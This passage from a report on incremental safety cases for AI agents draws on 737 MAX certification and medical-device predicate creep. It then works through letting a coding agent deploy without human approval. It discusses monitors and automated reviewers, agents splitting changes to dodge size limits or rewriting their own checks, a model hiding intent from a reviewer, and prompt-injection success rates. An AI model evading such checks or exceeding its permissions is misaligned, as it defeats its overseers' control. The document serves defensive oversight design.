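In a draft report after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it but no breach of the rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review likewise concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. It found that the rule worked for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, system integration or human factors. It thought that if FAA engineers had fully understood MCAS, they would probably have demanded a special analysis and found the danger.

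The 737 MAX is better evidence about interactions and old assumptions than about how small changes add up. The second version of the MCAS software could move the stabilizer four times as far as the first, a large change that a competent reviewer comparing the two should have stopped to question. The accumulated history mattered because Boeing kept the same sensor, carried over an untested assumption about pilots, and fitted the new function into old documents.

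### The reforms that followed

Boeing redesigned MCAS to use both sensors, and the FAA appointed an independent board to evaluate the redesign (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). Changing the rules for future aircraft has taken longer.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended that regulators assume a change affects the whole aircraft until the manufacturer shows otherwise. It called for mandatory reviews of the whole aircraft, including its crew, during certification. It also called for criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety features and needs a new certificate. FAA guidance on when a change is large enough to need a new certificate concentrated on the aircraft's structure and left out changes in software or in the crew's role, which are the changes that matter most for an AI agent.

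The NTSB made seven recommendations, including that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure and that the FAA develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots. In 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which tightened oversight of the work the FAA delegates, according to AeroXplorer's *FAA Moves to Accelerate Aircraft Certification With New Rule Proposal*.

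In August 2024, the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* standardized the agency's criteria for assessing the safety of aircraft systems, including flight controls. Five years earlier, the international team had urged the FAA to act on a working group's 2001 proposals for such assessments. Broderick's *FAA Targets 2025 For Changed Product Rule Update* reports that the agency aimed to complete three more reforms by the end of 2025: an updated Changed Product Rule, new guidance on pilots' reaction times, and a process to make sure FAA engineers know when a manufacturer changes a safety assessment. The third reform most directly addresses what went wrong in 2016.

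The FAA is also under pressure to make certification faster. In June 2026, it proposed rules that it expects to reduce the cost and time of certifying new and changed aircraft while keeping safety at least as high.

### Medical devices approved by resemblance

Medical devices are a clearer example of a long chain. A 510(k) submission compares a new device with an earlier one, which the FDA calls a predicate. The predicate may itself have reached the market by resembling an earlier device.

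*The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* traced the predicates of 77 meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. The median mesh cited one predicate directly but had 33 ancestors in all, and the chains went back about seven generations on average. One mesh had 165 ancestors. The true numbers are higher, because the public records left out the predicates in 128 cases.

If each comparison allowed a complication rate 10% higher than the predicate's, seven generations could nearly double the rate. The ancestry count shows only how many judgments of similarity connect a new device with an old one, not whether this happened with meshes. Makers may have improved their devices at some steps, and a device with a long ancestry can be safer than the first in its line.

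*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes "predicate creep" as the gradual change that results when the FDA repeatedly clears devices with slightly different technology or uses. It says researchers have identified this as one cause of some well-known device failures, including those of metal-on-metal hip implants. *Descriptive analysis of postmarket surveillance data for hip implants* reports that these failing implants may have exposed thousands of patients to high levels of toxic metals. Chromium and cobalt from the implants damaged muscle and bone, and some patients needed further surgery or were left with long-term disabilities.

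A chain of AI devices may be weaker evidence than a chain of physical ones. An engineer can compare the materials and dimensions of two hip implants, but two programs that detect the same disease may have been trained on data from different patients, so the engineer can't infer much from their shared purpose about whether they make the same mistakes.

### Comparing with a fixed baseline

For an agent that gains a permission every week, the simplest remedy is to compare each version with the last one that assessors examined in full, as the EU Code's rule on similar models normally requires. This avoids a chain of comparisons, but the company has to keep the old version and its tests in working order. The comparison also grows each week, so by the thirtieth the reviewer has to consider 30 new permissions instead of one.

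To track how small changes add up, the company should keep one up-to-date document listing everything the agent can do. The FAA never had such a document for MCAS. It should also include totals that people can check, such as the most money the agent could spend in a day, the number of records it could change before anyone noticed, and the number of actions each reviewer has to check. If one change doubles the limit on each payment and another doubles the number of payments a day, the agent could spend four times as much in a day.

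Such a list takes little effort to keep, but it covers only what someone chose to measure. Adding up estimated probabilities would be less useful, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in each estimate could hide the whole increase.

### Reviewing permissions in combination

An agent with 52 permissions has 1,326 pairs of them and 22,100 sets of three, too many to review one by one. Starting from a harm and working backward is more practical. For example, to steal money through the purchasing agent, a fraudster needs it to read a message, change a supplier's bank details and make a payment. If the agent can already do two of these things, the company should treat permission to do the third as a major change, however small it looks.

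This method depends on people thinking of the right harms, and studying only the worst case can mislead them. Boeing's analysis of combined failures covered the loss of one angle-of-attack sensor together with a false reading from the other. Because Boeing considered that combination catastrophic, it did not separately analyze a single false reading, the failure that caused both crashes.

### When to rebuild the safety case

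A company can also rebuild the whole safety case after a set number of changes. If each change may raise the risk by 5%, 14 changes can almost double it, so a company that will not accept a doubling should rebuild at least every 14 changes. It should rebuild immediately after some events, such as the release of a new model, a serious incident or the failure of an assumption that much of the argument depends on. A time limit is also useful, because the agent's work and the people trying to misuse the agent may change even if its permissions stay the same.

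Rebuilding a safety case also corrects a weakness that comes from patching it many times. Suppose each change puts a random fifth of the case in doubt. After ten changes, only about 11% of it would still rest on the original assessment. Engineers would have rechecked the rest against different versions of the agent, and nobody would have checked that all the parts were still consistent with each other.

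Rebuilding the safety case does not stop risk from drifting upward unless the company judges the result against a fixed limit. If the company accepts whatever risk it finds as the new baseline, the risk can double every quarter and be approved each time. The company should also ask whether the agent's original design is still suitable. For example, an agent built only to read records may keep no history of its changes when it is later allowed to edit them. Without that history, more reviews would not let staff undo its mistakes.

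Rebuilding a safety case takes substantial work, so when a rebuild is due after a fixed number of releases, teams are tempted to bundle several permissions into one release. Counting permissions instead of releases removes that temptation. If a weekly check takes half a day and a rebuild takes 20 working days, rebuilding every 13 weeks takes about 26 days of work a quarter, including the weekly checks, compared with 260 days for a full rebuild every week.

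### Making permissions expire

Without an expiry date, a permission lasts until someone decides to remove it, and that may be nobody's job. For example, AISI's outdated approval of open internet access was still in force at the time of the July 2026 incident. With an expiry date, the access would have ended unless someone justified it again.

Each of the purchasing agent's permissions could expire after 13 weeks. If the company grants one a week and renews half of those that expire, the agent will settle at about 26 permissions, with two renewal decisions a week. Without expiry, it would have 52 after a year and 104 after two. How much expiry helps depends on whether staff are willing to refuse renewals. If they renew nine in ten, the agent will eventually have about 130 permissions, and staff will face ten renewal decisions a week, which makes careless approval more likely.

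Renewing a permission should require evidence that the agent has used it and still needs it, and a review of what else the agent has gained since the last approval. A permission the agent hasn't used for 13 weeks is easy to refuse. Expiry can interrupt work, so a lapsed permission should block new tasks but let the agent finish or safely reverse the current one.

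## A worked revision: a coding agent may deploy without approval

An AI agent at an imaginary software company writes code changes, and a person approves each one before it takes effect. The company now wants to let the agent merge and deploy small changes to internal services, such as the staff directory, without approval. The model stays the same. The company's figures are illustrative, but the products and studies mentioned are real.

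### The baseline argument

The top claim is that the agent's changes to internal services cause, on average, no more than one serious outage or data leak a year. An outage is serious if it lasts more than an hour. Six claims support this:

| | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reviewers reject harmful changes before release | They caught all 300 faults that the company planted in the review queue |
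| 2 | The agent can reach live services only through a change a reviewer has approved | An audit of its account |
| 3 | No more than 0.5% of its changes are harmful | Reviewers' records for 26 weeks |
| 4 | It is not disposed to cause harm on purpose | Behavior tests, and 52,000 changes with no sign of sabotage |
| 5 | Staff can undo a bad release within an hour | All 20 bad releases of the past two years |
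| 6 | Its workspace has no internet connection | Failed attempts to reach outside addresses from inside it |

GitHub, where many companies store and review code, can enforce part of claim 2. According to GitHub's *Review output from Copilot*, if a repository requires approvals, they must come from someone other than the person who asked the Copilot agent for the change.

The safety case depends most on Claim 1. The agent makes 2,000 small changes a week and reviewers reject 10, so they approve 99.5%. That could mean that the agent is good or that the reviewers are careless, and PagerDuty points out the same ambiguity in its own measure of how often people approve its agent's work unchanged. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests, which suggests that many click through by reflex.

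The two can be told apart by planting faults. In a study for Anthropic, a research vendor swapped one permission prompt for a clearly dangerous command in the sessions of 1,053 paid testers. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for the automated check. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so reviewers who know a codebase may do much better. From its result, the imaginary company can conclude with 95% confidence that its reviewers' miss rate is below 1%.

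Suppose reviewers had caught only half of the planted faults. Ten rejections a week would then imply 20 harmful changes, 10 of which were already going live. Automated checks that caught 80% would let only 4 through, so replacing review with them would be an improvement. But the top claim would probably have been false even with review in place, and the company would have to fix the existing safety case before updating it.

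### What the company adds, deletes and modifies

The company gives the agent a credential to deploy code and adds a set of automated checks. It removes the requirement for human approval of small changes to listed services. It also modifies its monitoring, which must now link each fault to the release that caused it and restore the previous version.

This change gives the agent more autonomy in two ways, by reducing review and by widening its permissions. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has a separate control for each. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox mode, which limits what the agent can technically do, and an approval policy, which determines when it has to ask for approval. A customer can have an automated reviewer answer the requests without changing the sandbox, but the imaginary company is also expanding what the agent is allowed to do.

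Letting Claude Code deploy to production without approval would require overriding a default. Anthropic's documentation describes an auto mode in which a second model reviews actions in place of the user. By default, that model blocks production deployments and blocks merging any change that no human has approved. Anthropic advises against using auto mode to replace review of sensitive operations.

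The company must also define "small". It counts a change as small if it is no more than 50 lines and doesn't touch stored data, passwords, access rights, or the files that control testing and deployment. The last exclusion stops the agent from rewriting the checks that restrain it. GitHub similarly warns that if its automated workflows run without approval, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or reach its secrets.

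A size limit creates a new hazard, because the agent could split a large change into ten small ones. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* presents the incentive to split changes up as a benefit, since small changes are easier to check and undo. But ten changes that each look harmless can add up to one that needed a person's judgment. The company therefore needs a seventh claim, that the agent can't release a large change in pieces. To support it, a program counts the lines the agent has changed in each service over a week and calls in a reviewer when the total passes 200.

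### Labeling the claims

Tracing the change through the argument with the algorithm for car software gives these labels:

| Claim | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reviewers reject harmful changes | Revise | It names the deleted approval step |
| 2. Only approved changes go live | Revise | It names the deleted approval step |
| 3. At most 0.5% are harmful | Recheck | Its evidence names the reviewers |
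| 4. No disposition to harm | Reuse | It names nothing that has changed |
| 5. Staff can undo a bad release | Recheck | The monitoring has changed |
| 6. No internet connection | Reuse | The workspace is the same |

The label on claim 4 is wrong. A reviewer saw each of the 52,000 changes before it could take effect, so an agent inclined to sabotage had little to gain by trying. Claim 3 uses evidence from the same 26 weeks and has the right label only because someone happened to describe that evidence as reviewers' records.

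An engineer corrects this by adding a line of context to claim 4: "observed while a person reviewed every change before release". This line refers to the approval step, which the company is deleting. When the engineer runs the algorithm again, it labels the line "revise" and moves claim 4 and its evidence to "recheck".

Claim 6 is still true, but it now protects the company less. If the agent can deploy code to a service that has an internet connection, that code can send out data even though the agent's own workspace can't. The company therefore lists only services without outside connections.

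### What detection and rollback must achieve

If reviewers caught every harmful change, they stopped 10 a week (0.5% of 2,000 changes). If automated checks catch 80% of these, 2 a week will get through, or 104 a year. To keep to one serious outage or leak a year, staff would have to undo 103 of the 104 in time, about 99%.

The evidence for claim 5 is far too weak once the agent can deploy without approval. Twenty successful drills in a row show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 14%. That was enough when reviewers caught almost everything harmful, but with 104 harmful releases a year, a 14% failure rate would allow about 14 serious ones. To show a 99% success rate with the same confidence, the company would need about 310 drills without a failure.

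Rollback also can't undo everything. If one in 20 of the harmful changes that got through destroyed data or exposed a password, the company would suffer about five irreversible harms a year, however quickly its staff responded. The definition of a small change has to exclude changes that could cause such harms, because no later step in the process can stop them.

Staff have less than the full hour to respond to a fault, because restoring the old version takes part of it. At Intercom, code takes an average of 12 minutes to go from merging to running in production. If restoring the old version takes as long, staff have 48 minutes to notice the fault and decide what to do. They may also have to do this at night. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that the peak time for merging moved from the afternoon to between 6 and 10 p.m. after the web-hosting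 company let an AI agent approve low-risk changes to its largest codebase.

The company also can't count on somebody stepping in while the agent works. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real coding sessions, reports interruption rates of 3.5% to 5.2% and finds that users push back after about 46% of prompts. The users in both studies had a session open in front of them, but nobody will be watching most of the company's 2,000 deployments.

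A permission prompt before each deployment would be a weak substitute for review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action, such as running a privileged command, without looking closely.

### The new evidence

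The company first tests its new automated checks on the 260 changes that reviewers rejected over the past 26 weeks. Its engineers used none of these changes to build the checks, and all of them had passed the company's ordinary tests. Including easier faults that the ordinary tests already catch would have inflated the new checks' score. The new checks stop 208 of the 260, or 80%. Allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be as low as 75%.

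Developers have reported higher figures for related tasks. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, found that OpenAI's automated reviewer stopped 90.3% of test actions in which an agent went dangerously beyond what the user wanted. In a snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 720 would have needed a person's approval. The reviewer denied 7 of them, and only 3 ended with the agent stopping to ask the user. This greatly reduces interruptions, but it doesn't show how many of the 713 approved actions a careful person would have refused.

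Next, the company runs 40 drills with the new monitoring, some of them at night and on weekends. In each, an engineer releases a faulty change to a copy of a service without telling the staff on duty. The staff restore the service within an hour every time, which puts the failure rate below about 7%.

Forty drills are enough evidence to let the agent deploy 100 changes a week without approval, but not 2,000. At 100 a week, even if the checks catch only 75% of harmful changes, about 6.5 a year would get through. Reviewers would still check the other 1,900 changes a week, and if they miss 1% of the harmful ones, about 5 more a year would get through. If staff fail to undo 7% of these 11 or 12 changes in time, the company can expect about 0.8 serious outages or leaks a year, which is just within the limit.

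For claim 4, the company gives the agent the credential on a copy of its internal systems, with no reviewer, and sets it 300 tasks. Some can be finished only by exceeding the permission, for instance by changing a service that isn't on the list. Testers also look for unrequested work on services that *are* on the list, because *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that an agent can respect its permissions while exceeding the scope of its task. The agent neither exceeds its permission nor does unrequested work on the listed services.

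This is the weakest part of the new evidence. Three hundred clean tasks put the rate of misuse below 1%, but at 100 changes a week, a rate just under 1% would still mean about one misuse a week. The automated checks don't make up for this weakness. Trębacz and colleagues caution that OpenAI's reviewer does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intent, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless. The company's best protection against misuse is that the credential works only on services where the agent can do limited damage.

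### The finished document

The delta safety case fits on a page or two, with the test results attached:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Change | The agent may deploy up to 100 small changes a week to five listed internal services without prior approval. The model, its other tools and its workspace stay the same. |
| Baseline | The safety case that assessors examined in full in September 2026. The agent has gained no other permissions since. |
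| Affected claims | 1 and 2 rewritten; 3, 4 and 5 rechecked; 6 reused, with a new limit on which services qualify; 7 added, on large changes released in pieces. |
| New evidence | Checks stopped 208 of 260 changes that reviewers had rejected. Staff passed 40 of 40 drills. The agent misused the credential in none of 300 tests. |
| Remaining doubt | The agent may behave differently once nobody reviews its work first. The estimate of 0.8 serious harms a year leaves little margin and excludes deliberate sabotage. |
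| Decision | Approved for 100 changes a week. Refused for all 2,000. |
| Conditions for withdrawal | A serious outage or leak; any use of the credential outside the list; two harmful changes past the checks within four weeks; a gap in the logs. |
| Expiry | March 8, 2027, 13 weeks after the start, or earlier if the model changes. |

The entry for remaining doubt should name the claim the signatory is taking partly on trust. In this case, that is claim 4, which would have been accepted without comment in the first round of labeling.

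The threshold of two harmful changes is based on the company's own estimate. If the checks catch 80%, an average of 0.4 harmful changes should get past them in four weeks, and the chance of two or more getting past is only about 6%. If the true rate were five times as high, the chance of reaching two in the first four weeks would be 59%. A threshold of one would lead to an earlier suspension if the rate were too high, but it would also suspend the permission about a third of the time even if the estimate were correct.

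Before removing any reviews, Vercel also decided that it would end the experiment if reverts (changes that engineers undo) or rollbacks rose above three times their usual rate, or if its team turned against the idea. None of the 671 changes that skipped review was later reverted. Vercel puts the upper limit on the revert rate at 0.6%, which is reassuring for 671 low-risk changes but would still allow 12 reverts in a week with 2,000 changes.

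All these conditions depend on records. Only 20% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey logged or audited what their agents did, and Codex doesn't export such logs unless the customer turns the feature on. A company without logs would probably notice an outage, but it might never learn that the agent had used its credential on the wrong service.

If the company withdraws the permission, its reviewers can take over again at once, because they still handle 1,900 changes a week.

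To raise the limit later, the company could copy part of Meta's system for releasing low-risk changes without human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. Engineers reverted them a third as often as other changes, and they caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Meta chose these changes because they looked safe, so the comparison doesn't show that the system reviews as well as people do.

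Meta's method of choosing which changes to review is more useful here. A model scores each change for risk, and flagging the riskiest 10% can catch 60% of the changes that cause incidents. With an equally good score, the company could send 200 of its 2,000 weekly changes to reviewers, who would stop 6 of the 10 harmful ones. The automated checks would catch 80% of the other 4, so 0.8 a week would get through instead of 2. But if the score and the checks miss the same harmful changes, 2 a week could still get through.

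Meta also grants autonomy to each automated source of changes based on its record. An AI tool's set of instructions for one kind of change qualifies only after 60 days with no production incidents and few reverts. It then gets a daily limit, which can rise if its record is good.

### If the agent also gets internet access

Suppose the company also wants the agent to read documentation and download software from the web. This takes one more line in a settings file, but none of the six original claims, as revised for deployment, can keep the label "reuse":

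| Claim | Label | What the company must redo |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Checks stop 80% of harmful changes | Recheck | Test them on code that an outsider wrote to get past them |
| 2. The agent can release only small changes to listed services | Revise | Cover outside systems, which it can now act on too |
| 3. At most 0.5% are harmful | Recheck | Measure the rate again with web pages and downloaded code among the inputs |
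| 4. No disposition to harm | Recheck | Repeat the tests with hostile text and chances to harm outsiders |
| 5. Staff can undo a bad release | Revise | Find ways to stop leaks early, because rollback can't retrieve data |
| 6. No internet connection | Revise | Replace the claim, which is now false |

The top claim also has to change, because it covers only the company's own outages and leaks, and the agents in AISI's July incident acted against people outside the institute. Since the company needs a new top claim and can't reuse the support beneath the old one, it is close to writing a new safety case.

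The largest new hazard is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in a web page or file. Anthropic commissioned an outside test with 72 attack scenarios, each run 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's automated reviewer.

Even a test in which no attack succeeds leaves a wide range of possible success rates, because repeated runs of one scenario may not be independent. The upper limit on the success rate is about 0.4% for 720 independent trials and about 4% for 72. If the agent reads 50,000 pages a week and one in 10,000 contains an attack, it would meet five attacks a week. About one attack a year would succeed at a 0.4% success rate, and about one every five weeks at 4%. The attacks had been tuned against an older Claude model, so an attacker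 who practiced on the current one might do better.

The company could request narrower internet access for the agent. For its own work, OpenAI lets Codex reach expected sites, blocks others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, rather than giving it open-ended access. If the agent could reach only the site that supplies the company's software packages, it would still bring in code written by strangers, but an attacker would have far fewer ways to send it instructions or receive the company's data. The company would also have only one connection to test instead of the whole web.
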